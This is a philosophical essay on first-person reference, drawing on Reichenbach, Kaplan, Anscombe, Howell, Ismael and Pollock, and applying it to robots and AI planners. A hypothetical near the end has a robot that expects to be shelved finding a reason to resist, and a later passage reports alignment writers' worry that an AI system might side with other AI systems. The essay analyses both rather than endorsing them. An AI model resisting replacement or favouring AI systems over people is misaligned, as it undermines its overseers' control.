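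His argument is weaker for the economy than for the calculators. We can state the rule "reverse the sign" before either machine displays anything, and then use one display to predict the other. Someone matching the economy to the agent's function would probably have to see what the economy does before choosing the match. Such a match wouldn't help the agent predict anything, so she would have no reason to imagine the economy changing with her choice. This test doesn't draw a sharp boundary, but it excludes matches made up afterwards.

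Another reply is that many philosophers' views also require facts about what a physical system computes. Anyone who thinks that whether an animal suffers depends on what its brain computes must suppose that the brain computes some things and not others. So the problem isn't peculiar to functional decision theory. But this reply doesn't solve the problem, and MacAskill could reject that view of the mind.

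Some defenders accept that the dependence is partly subjective, as many statisticians accept that probabilities are. They point to simple models, much like Slepnev's, in which an agent's possible outcomes come from what it can prove. In Slepnev's model, the texts of A and U and the rules of proof determine which parts of the world the agent counts as depending on its decision. But U is a program, so whoever wrote it has already decided what each part of the world computes.

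Even if we can say what a predictor computes, her prediction may not depend on the agent's function. MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to take one box and the English both, and that the predictor only asks where people come from. She can do better than chance, but she doesn't model anyone's reasoning, so nothing she does fits the description "this very function". The theory then seems to recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill objects that the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor made her prediction. A defender can accept the recommendation, since the agent's reasoning doesn't affect where the agent was born.

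## "The thinker of this thought"

"This very function" fits every machine that computes the function, and "the robot that runs this text" fits every robot with the same program. Both phrases describe an agent by a type. A description can instead mention a single token, which can be the description's own. Suppose the storeroom robots define SELF as "the robot whose memory holds this symbol". If all three store this definition, there are three tokens of it, and each describes the robot that stores it.

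Philosophers call phrases like "the thinker of this thought" token-reflexive descriptions. Hans Reichenbach used them in *Elements of Symbolic Logic* (1947) to analyse words such as "I", "now" and "this". As Kaplan (1989) reports in *Demonstratives*, Reichenbach held that "I" means the same as "the person who utters this token", that "now" means the time at which someone utters the token, and that "this table" means the table the speaker points at while uttering it.

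Reichenbach therefore had to explain only the phrase "this token". *On Compulsive Talkers* (Kirkpatrick, 2024) describes the device Reichenbach invented to do this, a pair of arrow-shaped quotation marks. Ordinary quotation marks around a word make a name for the word, and anyone can repeat the name. Reichenbach's arrows make a sign for the one token between them. If someone copies the sign onto another page, the copy stands for the token on that page.

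### From utterances to thoughts

An agent may need to think about itself without speaking. Howell (2006), in *Self-Knowledge and Self-Reference*, looks for a version of the analysis that works for silent thought. He starts from the puzzle that Descartes found nothing more certain than that he was thinking, but David Hume looked inward for the thinker and found only perceptions such as heat, cold, love and hatred. An amnesiac in a sensory deprivation tank seems to know nothing that would single him out, yet he can still think "I exist".

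Howell answers that the amnesiac does know something, because he is aware of wondering who he is. But a description of the kind of thought he is having isn't enough to pick him out. Howell imagines a hundred people who wake in such tanks with temporary amnesia. Several of them will probably think "Where in the world am I?" first, so "the person thinking 'Where in the world am I?'" fits more than one of them. Howell therefore uses a description that refers to a particular sensation, or token, "the person having this sensation". The thinker attends to that sensation, which is itself part of the thought. Howell uses this description to define other words, so "here" means the place where the person having this sensation is.

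The linguist and philosopher James Higginbotham gave a related analysis in "Remembering, Imagining, and the First Person" (2003). If Mary expects to win, she is in a state of expecting, e, and she expects that the subject of e will win. The state is about whoever is in it, so Mary doesn't need a name for herself or a picture of herself to have this expectation.

A causal version replaces the description with the rule that "I" refers to whoever produced it. Kapitan's *Agency and First-Person Reference* (2012) discusses this rule as it appears in Lucy O'Brien's *Self-Knowing Agents*. For a machine, the rule becomes "whatever produced this symbol". Even if we set aside Putnam's reply that a causal rule is "just more theory", this one is vague, because a programmer typed the symbol, a compiler translated it, and a processor wrote it into the robot's memory. A human speaker's "I" usually has one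 obvious producer, but a robot's designer would have to specify which producer counts, for example with "the robot whose controller last wrote this symbol".

### Why identical models can pick out different robots

Kaplan imagines identical twins, Castor and Pollux. Experimenters raise them in matching surroundings and correct any differences that begin to appear between their brains. Each twin sincerely says, "My brother was born before I was." Only Castor is right, although both are in the same psychological state.

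The token-reflexive analysis explains how this can happen. A token t of "I" carries the description "the x such that x produced t". Castor's token t₁ and Pollux's token t₂ are of the same type, but only Castor produced t₁ and only Pollux produced t₂. Each description meets Russell's conditions, and they pick out different people because they contain different tokens.

The same analysis works for robots that no ordinary description can separate. In the row of three robots without a lamp, exchanging A and C was a symmetry. If we add each robot's token of SELF to the model, together with the relation "x's memory holds t", the exchange is still a symmetry as long as it also exchanges A's token with C's. So no description in the model's vocabulary fits A alone. But "this symbol" isn't part of that vocabulary. When the phrase is in A's memory, it refers to a symbol that only A holds.

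It therefore matters where the designers store the definition. If the robots all read it from one file on the ceiling camera's computer, there is only one token and no robot's memory holds it, so the description fits nothing.

Kaplan warns against concluding that each of us has a private picture of himself that goes with "I". If Castor had such a picture, his twin Pollux would have it too. If both were a little self-deceived, the picture might fit neither of them, and it might even fit a third person. Similarly, only someone at the exact centre of the Sahara can call that place "here", but it may look like any other stretch of desert.

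### Whether a silent speaker would vanish

Kaplan's best-known objection to Reichenbach is that "I" can't mean the same as "the person who utters this token". The sentence "If no one were to utter this token, I would not exist" is false, since the speaker could have kept quiet and still existed. But if the two expressions meant the same, the sentence would mean that this token would have no utterer if nobody uttered it, which seems true.

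The usual reply relies on Kripke's distinction between fixing a referent and giving a meaning. The rule about tokens picks out the speaker, and "I" then stands for that person even in situations where he says nothing. Kaplan accepts that the rule fixes the referent. His invented word "dthat" turns a description into a term for whatever the description actually fits, and he thought "dthat [the person who utters this token]" came much closer to a synonym for "I".

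Howell accounts for both roles by saying that an "I"-thought has two contents. When he thinks "I am thinking", the private content is that the person having this sensation is thinking, and the public content is that Robert Howell is thinking. We use the public content to judge whether the thought would be true in other situations. The private content explains what Howell would learn if he had amnesia and found out who he was. The public content can't explain this, because it would only be that Howell is Howell, which he already knew.

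Kirkpatrick defends Reichenbach's original analysis. He argues that Kaplan's objection works only if the same token could have occurred in another possible world. If it could, then in the nearest world where nobody utters it, "the person who utters this token" fits nobody, and Kaplan's sentence comes out true. If a token can occur in only one world, the description always picks out the person who uttered it in that world. That person still exists in the nearest world where nobody utters it, so the sentence comes out false, as it should. Reichenbach held that a token can't occur twice at different times, but he said little about other possible worlds and would probably have disliked the notion.

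A robot that plans needs the same protection. Suppose it considers wiping its memory to free space. If SELF meant "the robot whose memory holds this symbol", nothing would fit SELF after the wipe, and the planner would predict that the robot will disappear. If the description were used only beforehand, to fix what SELF refers to, the planner would predict that the robot will still be there with an empty memory.

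### What the word "this" contributes

"This" is itself a demonstrative, so the analysis may seem to explain one reflexive designator by using another. Howell admits the point but still counts the analysis as progress. Saying "this" to oneself accompanies an act of attention, which we understand fairly well, and the sensation one attends to is easy to find. No such act accompanies "I", and Hume couldn't find what it refers to.

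We can test what "this" contributes by replacing it. Suppose the robots' symbols have serial numbers and A's is number 4711. "The robot whose memory holds symbol 4711" fits only A, just as the original description did. But B and C can now use the phrase for A too, and A can use it without realising that it is the robot in question. The words "the robot whose memory holds" are the same for every robot, so the position of the token must determine which robot the original phrase picks out. The descriptive words relate the token to a robot, whereas other words would have related it to a memory chip or a moment in time.

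In Howell's human example, someone announces that he is about to stamp on Howell's foot and names the resulting pain "Bobby". He stamps, and thinks, "The person having Bobby is thinking." His thought is about the same pain and the same person as Howell's own first-person thought, but it isn't a first-person thought. Even Howell might use the name without realising that Bobby is the pain he feels. Howell concludes that a thought's content isn't enough to make it first-person, and that the thinker must also have brought the sensation into the thought by attending to it.

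O'Brien finds a similar gap in the causal rule. As Kapitan explains, O'Brien returns to Lewis's two gods and supposes that both know the rule for "I" and who makes each utterance. When the god on the tallest mountain says "I throw down manna", both gods can work out that "I" refers to the god on the tallest mountain. But knowing the rule doesn't help that god discover that he is the one who spoke.

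### Anscombe's "A"-users

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought that such gaps revealed a mistake about what kind of word "I" is. Her essay "The First Person" (1975), reprinted in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*, examines the common explanation that "I" is the word each person uses to speak of himself. She imagines that John Smith speaks of a John Horatio Auberon Smith, perhaps named in a will, without knowing that he is that man. He is speaking of himself, but not in the way he would with "I". If "himself" in the explanation means only "the same man", the explanation covers this case too and so fails to explain "I". If it means "he himself", in the sense Castañeda studied, we can explain it only by using "I", and the explanation is circular.

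Anscombe then describes people who each have two names. One is a letter from B to Z, marked on the chest and back where its owner can't see it. The other is "A", which everyone has on the inside of the wrist. People use "A" to report their own actions, relying on observation, inference and what others tell them. If B says "A opened the door", we check the report by finding out whether B did. B can make mistakes, for example by seeing an "A" on someone else's wrist and taking the wrist for his own. Anscombe suggests that readers who find these people too inhuman imagine machines that turn the images on their scanners into reports.

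Each of these people uses "A" only to speak of himself, and usually gets it right. Yet Anscombe thinks they may have no self-consciousness. B knows a lot about an object that happens to be B, and he has a name for it, but nothing in the story requires him to think of it as himself.

Noonan, in *The First Person and "The First Person"*, sets out Anscombe's argument that "I" is not a referring expression, any more than "if" is. She considers three ways in which "I" might refer. If it were a name, its user would need some idea of what it names, but the amnesiac in the tank has none. If it were a demonstrative like "this", something would have to be present to him. The only candidate would be a Cartesian ego, a self that does nothing but think, and he would still have to recognise the same ego from one thought to the next. If it were a description, it would have to be "the sayer of this", where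 thinking counts as saying. Anscombe asks what could justify the assumption that this thought has just one thinker.

*Forma de Vida* recounts that Gareth Evans rejected this "extraordinary conclusion" in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). He compared "I" with "here". A man in the tank can think "It is quiet here" about the place he occupies even though he receives no information from it, because he is still disposed to let such information guide his thoughts if any arrives. He can think about himself in the same way, without first finding anything that is present to him. Evans added a condition, which Ismael quotes in *Me, again*. To have a genuine idea of himself, the man must know what it would be for "I am that person" to be true, where "that person" identifies someone in a way that others could also use.

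Anscombe left words like "here" and "now" off her list, and Noonan thinks "I" is a word of that kind. He restates the explanation she attacked without the word "himself": for any person x, when x uses "I", x refers to x. This explanation isn't circular, and it isn't true of any name. It also makes it easy to explain why, as Garret (1994) notes in *Anscombe and the First Person*, someone's statement "I am F" is true exactly when that person is F. *Re-reading Anscombe on 'I'* (2018) interprets her more mildly, as denying only that "I" refers in a demanding sense that goes back to Frege. Her point about the "A"-users holds either way, since a rule that correctly assigns a referent to each use of a word doesn't ensure that the word's users think of themselves as themselves.

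Noonan also concedes a point to her. He changes the story so that "A" means whatever its user gets those special close-up views of. If technicians then rewired B so that he got those views of C, B could correctly call C "A". A robot whose SELF meant "the robot that my arm camera shows" would have the same problem if someone swapped two cables. Noonan concludes that "I" can refer but isn't guaranteed to, because in some circumstances too many things will be equally eligible to be its referent.

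### Mistakes about who

In "Self-Reference and Self-Awareness" (1968), the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker described a kind of mistake that is impossible in some "I"-thoughts. Suppose several people have fallen in a heap, and one sees a bleeding arm and thinks, "My arm is bleeding." He may be right that the arm is bleeding but wrong that it is his. If he feels pain and thinks, "I am in pain," he can't be right that someone is in pain but wrong about who it is. Shoemaker called thoughts like the second immune to error through misidentification. They can still be false in other ways. Someone who thinks, "I see a canary," may be looking at a yellow leaf, but he hasn't mistaken another person's experience for his own.

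This is hard to explain if people pick themselves out by a description. Someone who did so would reason that the F is in pain and that he is the F, and the second step could be wrong. To check it, he would have to find something he knew to be true of both the F and himself. If he had learned that fact about himself by identifying someone as himself, he would have to check that identification too, and so on. So he must know some things about himself without identifying anyone as himself.

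Howell's description avoids the problem in the simplest case. "The person having this pain is in pain" can't be about the wrong person, because the thinker picks himself out by the same pain he reports. But if he picks himself out by this pain and then thinks "I hear a bell", his thought is true only if whoever has the pain also hears the bell. O'Brien makes a similar objection to the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, who explained "I" as "the thinker of these thoughts". If "these" means "my", the explanation is circular, and if it doesn't, the thinker has no guarantee that the thoughts are hers.

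Ismael answers that nobody makes this check. We treat one "I" in our thoughts as interchangeable with the next without checking that both refer to the same self, whereas with "today" we have to know whether the day has changed. Skipping the check is safe because the thoughts we combine are in fact all our own.

A robot can have a modest form of the same immunity. If a cable from A's battery sensor leads straight to the SELF entry, A's program doesn't work out whose battery is low, so it can't get that step wrong. But if a technician connects the cable to B's battery, A will be right that a battery is low and wrong about whose it is. O'Brien thinks people are no better protected from this error in bodily sensation, since a person could in principle receive such information from someone else's body.

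### Knowing oneself by acting

O'Brien looks to action for what is missing. On her account, someone who refers to herself with "I" must have mastered the rule that "I" refers to its user and must be aware of her own acts of thinking and speaking. This awareness doesn't come from observing herself and doesn't already involve "I". Together, the rule and the awareness let her know that she is referring to herself. O'Brien compares this with "you". A speaker who knows that "you" refers to the person she is addressing, and who is aware of that person in some other way, can combine that knowledge with that awareness.

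Awareness of one's acts is supposed to come from choosing them. Suppose someone believes P, that P implies Q, and that Q is false. She notices the conflict, considers what to think, and accepts Q. O'Brien holds that she can do this without ever thinking "I believe P". She is then entitled to call the change of belief hers, because it resulted from her own weighing of the possibilities.

Kapitan doubts that this avoids circularity. When he deliberates about how to get to his office, he considers whether he himself is to go by bicycle within the next fifteen minutes, rather than just "going by bicycle" or "going by car", which anybody could do. If his options take this form, they already contain the first-person thought that O'Brien wants to explain. She could say that they involve only a more primitive kind of self-awareness, but then it is trivial that he regards the chosen action as his,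 because he regarded every option that way from the start.

He also thinks that the rule for "I" helps listeners work out whom a speaker means, but doesn't help the speaker. A speaker produces the word because he is already thinking about himself, so he doesn't need to interpret it. Kapitan adds that many "I"-thoughts, such as "I feel warm", aren't actions or the result of any choice. In his own account, a person applies the concept "I" to the experiencer at the point from which he experiences the world. This means giving up the idea that we refer to ourselves without identifying anything.

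The circle is less of a problem for a robot. The option "drive to the charger" in A's planner needn't mention A, because the planner's commands reach only A's motors. But then the wiring makes the action A's, and the planner doesn't have to be aware of anything.

### Two agents on one processor, one agent on two

Anscombe asked what entitles us to assume a single thinker, and for machines this is a practical question. Even in one ordinary robot, the memory board, the controller and the whole robot all fit the description "the system whose memory holds this symbol", because each contains the symbol. The designer has to replace "system" with a more definite word, and the right word depends on how the machines are arranged.

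Suppose one server runs the programs for robots A and B, switching between them every few milliseconds. Each program has its own area of memory with its own token of SELF. If "system" means "computer", both tokens stand for the server. Only the server fits the description, but it has no wheels or battery, and neither program can use it to find its robot in the camera's file. If "system" means "running program", each token picks out a different program, as it should.

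But operating systems often save space by keeping a single copy of data that two programs share. If the server does this with SELF, both programs hold the same stored symbol, so "the running program whose memory holds this symbol" fits both. The designer can repair the definition by counting each reading of the symbol as a separate token. "The program carrying out this reading" fits one program each time, even if both programs read the symbol at the same moment on separate processors.

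Suppose a single robot has two computers, one for the left wheels and one for the right. They exchange data constantly and make every decision together. If only the left computer stores SELF, "the computer whose memory holds this symbol" picks out only half of the agent. If both store it, the description picks out a different computer for each token, although there is only one agent. "The agent whose memory holds this symbol" picks out the whole agent for both tokens, but only if something else already determines that the two computers make up one agent.

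If the link between the two computers fails, there may be no single right answer to what the description picks out. Suppose each computer can run the whole program alone, so the robot now has two planners. The left one decides to drive to the charger, and the right one decides to drive to the door. Both record "my battery is low", which is true of the robot they share. But "I have decided to drive to the door" is true of only the right planner. So "my" in the battery record has to refer to the robot, while "I" in the decision record has to refer to one of the two planners inside it.

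When the link comes back, the computers merge their records. If the program treats every "I" in the merged file as interchangeable, as Ismael says people do, it will conclude that it decided to drive to the charger and to the door at the same time. To avoid this, it has to keep track of which computer wrote each entry.

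## A robot with a description of itself and a robot with a bare "I"

A designer who wants a robot to think about itself may be able to give it an ordinary description, one that doesn't mention its own token. The designer would have to know enough about where the robot will work to guarantee that the description fits only that robot. The designer could also install a bare symbol with no associated description. Ismael and Pollock, who used the Lingens example to argue that a robot needs an "I", compare these two options from the designer's point of view. They assume the robot thinks by manipulating symbols, adopts goals, reasons about how to achieve them and then acts.

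### "The first type 17 robot constructed"

Suppose the designer writes the robot's goals in terms of "the first type 17 robot constructed". One goal might be that the first type 17 robot constructed is at the charger. If the designer also builds in knowledge of how to bring this about, the robot can plan and act without any word for itself. Ismael and Pollock accept that this would work if the description were certain to pick out the robot in any surroundings it was likely to meet. The description could meet that condition if the robot never left a building whose contents the designer knew.

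The robot's eyesight could rely on a description too. A camera on its head shows the distance and direction of things from the camera, so the robot needs an origin for its measurements. The designer can give it a model of the building that includes the robot's body, and a rule that places whatever the camera shows relative to the first type 17 robot constructed.

The robot has to follow this rule without checking it. It can't start by looking for the first type 17 robot in its field of view, because it can't work out where anything is until it has an origin. Ismael and Pollock conclude that the description "isn't really functioning descriptively". If the designer replaced the phrase throughout the program with a meaningless string of letters and left the rules alone, the robot would see, plan and drive exactly as before, as long as it had drawn no conclusions from the words themselves.

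The description causes problems when the robot draws conclusions from its words. Suppose the factory renamed the series before production began, so there has never been a type 17 robot. The robot steers safely for months, because the rule connects the phrase to its own camera. Then it reads the factory's records and learns that nothing fits the description. It now has reason to reject every judgement it has made about where things are, because each took the form "there is a crate two metres from the first type 17 robot constructed". Ismael and Pollock call such a design brittle, since the robot's knowledge of the world "will evaporate". The robot could ignore the records and carry on, but then it would be using the phrase as a name.

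Copying the program causes a different problem. If the factory installs it in the second type 17 robot, the description still fits the first robot, so the second robot will work to keep the first one's battery full. To prevent this, the designer would have to write a new description for every machine and make sure that each machine received the right one.

### A symbol with no description behind it

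Ismael and Pollock therefore think that a robot for unpredictable surroundings needs primitive symbols, beginning with "now" and "here". They compare it with a chess program, which has to distinguish the current position from possible later ones to plan its moves, but needs only an order of positions and the present tense to do so. Once the program starts to reason about how long things take, it needs terms for times, including "now". No description could define "now", because each moment would need a different one. "Here" supplies the origin for the robot's eyesight, and two further symbols supply the directions "in front" and "up". Once the robot knows something about its surroundings, it can ask where "here" is and answer in terms of walls and doors.

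A robot that only watched the world could stop at this point. Ismael and Pollock think a robot needs an "I" when it has goals for itself and has to work out how to achieve them. It must know what it can do, and it learns this by noticing what happened when it tried. So it has to distinguish moving its arm from someone else moving it, which requires some internal process that produces reports such as "I am trying to lift my arm". Even a robot with no goals for itself would need such reports to plan.

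The robot's memory has to use the same symbol. If the memory records only that some robot once lifted a crate, the robot can't conclude that it can lift crates. It needs the memory "I lifted a crate".

The symbol connects these processes. If the camera yields "there is a crate in front of me", the goal is "I am at the charger" and memory yields "I can push crates", the planner can combine all three. If each process used its own term, the planner would first have to check whether the three terms stood for the same thing.

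Simpler agents can do without the symbol "I", as the Z-landers do without a word for the place where they live. A robot that receives readings only from its own battery can just record "battery low". If other robots' readings arrive on the same channel, it also needs to record whose battery is low.

### The case for saying that the symbol stands for nothing

A designer can build all this without deciding what the "I" symbol stands for. Ismael and Pollock compare it to the pointer on a satellite navigation device, which moves across the map as the device moves. The pointer might stand for itself, for the device or for the device's location. The device works equally well on any of these readings, so its users can choose one by convention or leave it open. Ismael and Pollock hold that if users leave it open, there is no fact about what the pointer represents.

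They then develop this into an argument about the robot, which we can set out as follows:

1. What the robot's "I" stands for must follow from the rules by which the robot reasons with the symbol, together with the way its body is situated in the world.
2. Those rules and that situation don't determine any one thing as the referent.
3. If there is no particular thing that the symbol stands for as a matter of fact, it stands for nothing.
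4. The robot reasons and acts just as well if the symbol stands for nothing, so its behaviour gives us no reason to suppose that there is some further referent.
5. Therefore the robot's "I" stands for nothing, and its belief "I exist" is false.

Most of Ismael and Pollock's examples support the second premise by ruling out physical candidates. People place themselves at the point from which they see, somewhere behind the eyes. Ismael and Pollock imagine a creature with eyes on long stalks, whose point of view is about three feet in front of its head. A designer would naturally have the creature take itself to be at that point, where there is only air. If the creature is where it takes itself to be, it isn't a physical thing. The same would be true of a person whose point of view was inside a large hollow in the middle of her head.

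Ismael and Pollock argue that the creature can't give up its belief about where it is without also giving up beliefs such as "there is an apple on the table in front of me". It would then have no information left to work out where it really was. This is their reply to the objection that the creature is simply mistaken about its location.

Another of their agents has no point of view. It sees a room through cameras fixed in the corners, and it thinks with a box of electronics on the ceiling. The box uses radio to control robot hands that ride around the floor on small electric carts. The agent needs to know where its hands are, but never where it is itself. If we say the agent is wherever its hands are, we leave out the box. If we include the box because the agent can't work without it, we may also have to include the power station that supplies the room.

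Suppose someone takes the hands away for maintenance every night and leaves new ones. The agent says it remembers getting new hands every night of its "life" and carrying out plans that took several days. Ismael and Pollock argue that such reports are our only evidence, so the agent can't be identical with its hands. If asked where it is, the agent would reply that the question doesn't apply to it. They think it most reasonable to deny that it has a physical location, which implies that it isn't a physical thing.

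They raise similar doubts about human bodies. Suppose surgeons repair people with parts from a common store, and over the years two accident-prone people happen to exchange all their major organs. Neither will conclude that he has become the other. They also question whether a person goes wherever his brain goes. A footballer with an inoperable brain tumour might choose a new brain so that he could go on playing, especially if doctors could copy his memories into it.

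Ismael and Pollock conclude that the robot's "I" has no referent, not even a non-physical one. They argue that the robot's builders put only physical parts into it, and that a non-physical self would explain nothing it does. The robot can still reason, as Descartes did, from "I think" to "I exist", and a clever enough robot will also wonder what it is. They say that it "c-thinks" these things, meaning that its computer processes the corresponding symbols, whether or not anyone is there to think them.

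Since people need an "I" for the same reasons, the argument seems to apply to them too. Ismael and Pollock call the view that there are no selves "nolipsism", but they don't endorse it. A person's beliefs about where things are in relation to her imply that she exists, so she can't rationally believe that she doesn't. Yet we can describe the robot from outside as both rational and wrong. Ismael and Pollock end by admitting that "we really don't know what to conclude".

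### From "no definite thing" to "nothing"

The third premise confuses two claims. Let Ref(s, x) mean that the symbol s stands for x, and let D mean "it is a definite fact that". The claims are

¬∃x D Ref(s, x)

D ¬∃x Ref(s, x)

Even if no particular thing is definitely the referent, it doesn't follow that there is definitely no referent, as the word "here" shows. In a note to *Me, again*, Ismael considers someone in Sydney who says, "Let's meet back here in an hour." The speaker doesn't mean a region that includes Calcutta, but probably nothing determines exactly which of the countless overlapping regions around the two people she means. If the third premise were true, her "here" would refer to nothing, and her friend would have no place to return to.

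Philosophers often deal with vague terms by considering every acceptable candidate for what the term refers to. A sentence is true if it is true of all the candidates, false if it is false of all of them, and otherwise neither. The acceptable candidates for the storeroom robot's "I" might be the whole machine and its controller board. "I exist" and "I am in the storeroom" are true of both. If the machine weighs 40 kilograms and the board does not, "I weigh 40 kilograms" is neither true nor false. On this method, the robot is right that it exists, even though neither candidate is definitely what its "I" refers to.

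The navigation device is similar. Its pointer could stand for itself, the device or the device's location, which are all in the same place. Choosing among these three is a matter of convention, but choosing something outside them is not, since someone in Sydney who took the pointer to mark the Eiffel Tower would soon get lost.

However, this method requires at least one acceptable candidate, and the case of the eyes on stalks is meant to show that no physical candidate is acceptable. This argument assumes that the referent must fit what the creature believes about itself, in this case that it is at its point of view. It doesn't rely on there being too many candidates.

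But Ismael and Pollock began by arguing that "I" refers without a description, and one of their examples counts against this assumption. They imagine that Lingens wakes up believing about himself everything that Elvis Presley believes about himself, and they find it undeniable that his "I" and Elvis's still refer to different people. If Lingens can still refer to himself when he is wrong about his whole life, the creature can still refer to itself when it is wrong about its position by three feet.

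The creature can also keep its knowledge of apples. Ismael and Pollock themselves accept that eyesight need only locate things relative to "here", and that locating them relative to "me" is merely convenient for people. The creature could keep the belief that there is an apple two feet in front of here, and add the belief that it is itself three feet behind here. A robot with a camera on a long arm makes the same calculation whenever it allows for the arm's length.

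The ceiling agent's reports may rule out that it is the hands, which change every night, but they don't rule out that it is the box, which stays. Suppose technicians also replaced the box one night and copied its memory into the new one. The next morning's reports would describe the same unbroken history whether the agent had survived the change or a new agent had inherited its memories. So the reports can't settle what the agent is.

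The fourth premise is true in one respect, because the robot's program never has to look up what "I" stands for. But the symbol works only because it is connected to the sensors and motors of one machine. If someone cut those connections, the robot would stop driving to the charger when its battery was low. On a causal account of reference, the same connections make the symbol stand for that machine, so the designer has built something for the symbol to represent, contrary to what Ismael and Pollock say.

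### Pollock's answer

Pollock tried to resolve the puzzle alone in *Virtual Machines and the Mind/Body Problem* (2005), before the joint chapter was published. He begins with what computer scientists call a virtual machine. Opening a word processor, for example, creates a machine for handling text. Two copies of the program running on one computer are two such machines, and neither is the computer itself.

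Pollock considers whether a person is the virtual machine that does their thinking. He rejects this because a virtual machine is defined by a table of which states lead to which others, so any change to the table produces a different machine. A stroke that leaves someone unable to recall the names of vegetables changes the table, but nobody thinks that one person has replaced another.

Pollock concludes that a person is a further object, made up of different thinking machines at different times. He compares a person to a statue, which can outlast the lump of clay it is made of. While the statue is made of that clay, it shares the clay's position on the table. In the same way, Pollock can have his body's properties, such as weighing 170 pounds, without being identical with his body. On this view, people are large objects that include their whole bodies, so there is no need to look for a small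 object at the point from which a person sees.

The limits of such an object are vague. People recognise themselves over time mainly through memories of the form "I did that", which are mostly reliable but leave some cases undecided. Pollock thinks there is sometimes no answer to whether a person still exists, as in advanced Alzheimer's disease or a coma from which the patient may not recover. In effect, he keeps some of the second premise and gives up the third, since a term whose referent has vague limits still has a referent.

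This also answers the complaint that a self would be an unnecessary addition to the robot. Pollock's object adds nothing to the body and its program except another way of counting the same matter as one thing over time. A critic who thinks that a clay statue is only clay, with no statue existing in addition to it, won't accept this, but that critic also has to deny that many things other than selves exist.

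### Ismael's later view

The published version of *Me, again* (2010) gives a different account. It starts from people's habit of replacing one token of "I" with another without checking that both refer to the same thing. Whatever actually connects these tokens determines what "I" refers to. Ismael argues that the connections are causal links inside the head, which carry information between thoughts without passing through the senses or speech. Each token of "I" therefore refers to the connected stream of thoughts and experiences that contains it.

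This gives a clearer answer about the ceiling agent. Its thoughts and memories form a stream in the box. Giving it new hands doesn't interrupt the stream. The power station supplies current but no memories, so it isn't part of the stream.

The philosopher Huw Price doubted that "I" was special in this respect. He considered a third-grade class that says, "We have big plans for this class next year." "This class" may mean the same children, who will be in fourth grade by then, or next year's third graders. On either reading, the class can't fail to refer to itself. Ismael answers that a child has to know which reading the speaker intends, whereas people use "I" without choosing between readings. She compares this to keeping a small child indoors, which a parent can do by teaching the child a rule that the child has to understand, or by locking the door. In her view, the separation between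 heads works like the locked door. It keeps people from exchanging their own "I" for someone else's, so they don't need a rule about what counts as the same self.

The class example still helps explain the robot. This year both readings pick out the same children, so nobody has to choose between them. They pick out different children only when the school year ends. Similarly, a robot's body, program and stream of memories stay together on an ordinary day.

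In the *Précis*, Ismael says "I" is as equivocal as "here" or "now". Depending on the context, it may cover only the present thought, a whole remembered life, or a person's core commitments. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people use "I" unambiguously. The two fit together best if that claim is about memory and inference, where only one stream matters, and the different meanings arise when people talk about what they are.

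Even a stream of thought may not be a single thing. Ismael compares it to a river. Someone who points at the water and says "this river" assumes that it doesn't branch, and may be wrong. If a stream of thought divides in two, both later parts belong with the earlier part but not with each other. Ismael accepts that if this means subjects aren't objects, then Descartes's "I" has no object to refer to, though she denies that there would then be no selves. Programs can divide in this way whenever someone copies them.

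### What each kind of self-reference does to a goal

Copying also reveals differences between goals that had seemed identical. Suppose robot 17 works alone in the storeroom, and its designer wants it to look after itself. The designer could give it any of three goals. A *de re* goal is about a particular thing, whatever that thing is like, as in "protect robot 17", where "robot 17" is just a name for that machine. A *de dicto* goal is about whatever fits a description, as in "protect the robot on duty in the storeroom". A *de se* goal is about the agent that has the goal, as in "protect myself". While robot 17 works alone, all three lead to the same behaviour. The table shows which robot each goal concerns after various changes.

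| Change | "Protect robot 17" | "Protect the robot on duty" | "Protect myself" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technicians copy the program into robot 18, a spare. The goal is the copy's. | robot 17 | robot 17 | robot 18 |
| Robot 18 takes over the storeroom. The goal is robot 17's. | robot 17 | robot 18 | robot 17 |
| The owner closes the storeroom. The goal is robot 17's. | robot 17 | no robot | robot 17 |
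| Technicians move the program and its memory into robot 18, which goes on duty, and put robot 17 on a shelf. The goal is the program's. | robot 17 | robot 18 | robot 18 |

Which of the three is best depends on the purpose. An owner who wants the storeroom guarded should prefer the description, because the goal then passes to whichever machine has the job. An owner with a valuable prototype should prefer the name, which makes every copy protect the prototype. "Protect myself" suits a fleet in which each machine should look after its own battery, and the designer can install it unchanged in all of them.

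The last row leaves open whether, after the move, the program's "myself" stands for robot 18 or for something that is now in robot 18. The robot's daily work never required an answer, but the difference matters if robot 17 learns the evening before what the technicians intend. If "myself" stands for the machine that holds the symbol, the robot is about to go on a shelf and has a reason to resist. If it stands for the stream of memories, the robot can expect to be at work as usual the next day. So the fourth premise may hold for driving to the charger, but a planner can't ignore what "myself" stands for when its options include moving the program.

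If the technicians leave the program running in both machines, the robot that adopted the goal "protect myself" the day before has two successors, and the goal doesn't specify which one to protect. Pollock thinks we can't settle such cases by stipulation for people, because a person who asks whether she will survive is using a concept she already has, and a stipulation would replace it with another. But a robot's designer can specify, before the robot first runs, whether the goal covers only this machine or every later run that inherits its memory.

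A value that an AI system learns by watching people can be read in the same three ways. Suppose the system observes that people care about human suffering. If it adopts this value *de re*, it will care about humans. If it adopts the value *de dicto*, it will look for the property that people give as their reason for caring, such as the ability to reason, and will care about anything that has it, perhaps including itself. Ismael and Pollock remark that even a person's wish for world peace is a wish for peace in her own world among beings like her. If the system adopts the value *de se*, as concern for "beings like us", and applies "us" to itself, it will care about AI systems.

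Some writers on AI alignment think the last reading describes people most accurately, because evolution favours concern for one's own kind. They worry that a system which learned human values correctly would therefore side with other AI systems. But a system can learn what someone values without adopting it word for word. A bodyguard who knows that his client wants to protect himself protects the client. A system makes this mistake only if it copies "us" into its own goals without changing it to "humans".

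The conversion may have a drawback. A person's concerns for "us" share a basis, so if she changes her mind about who belongs to "us", they all change together. A system that stores a separate goal about humans in place of each concern would have to revise the goals one at a time, unless its designers also recorded why the goals were there.

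## An agent that finds its body by acting

The storeroom robot's "I" works because wires connect the symbol to one set of motors. The robot may still not know which entry in the ceiling camera's picture shows the body those motors move. It can find out by sending the command "forward" and watching which entry changes. It is then looking for "the thing that moves when I send this command", a description it can use without knowing its own appearance or location.

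### Sixty-four candidates

Suppose a screen shows 64 identical dots, and an agent controls one of them. At each step, the agent sends a command chosen at random from up, down, left and right. Its dot always moves as commanded, while the other 63 move independently of the commands. After each step, the agent crosses off every dot that moved in a direction other than the one commanded.

A wrong dot matches a command by chance one time in four, so it survives k steps with probability 1/4ᵏ. The expected number of wrong dots left is

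63 / 4ᵏ

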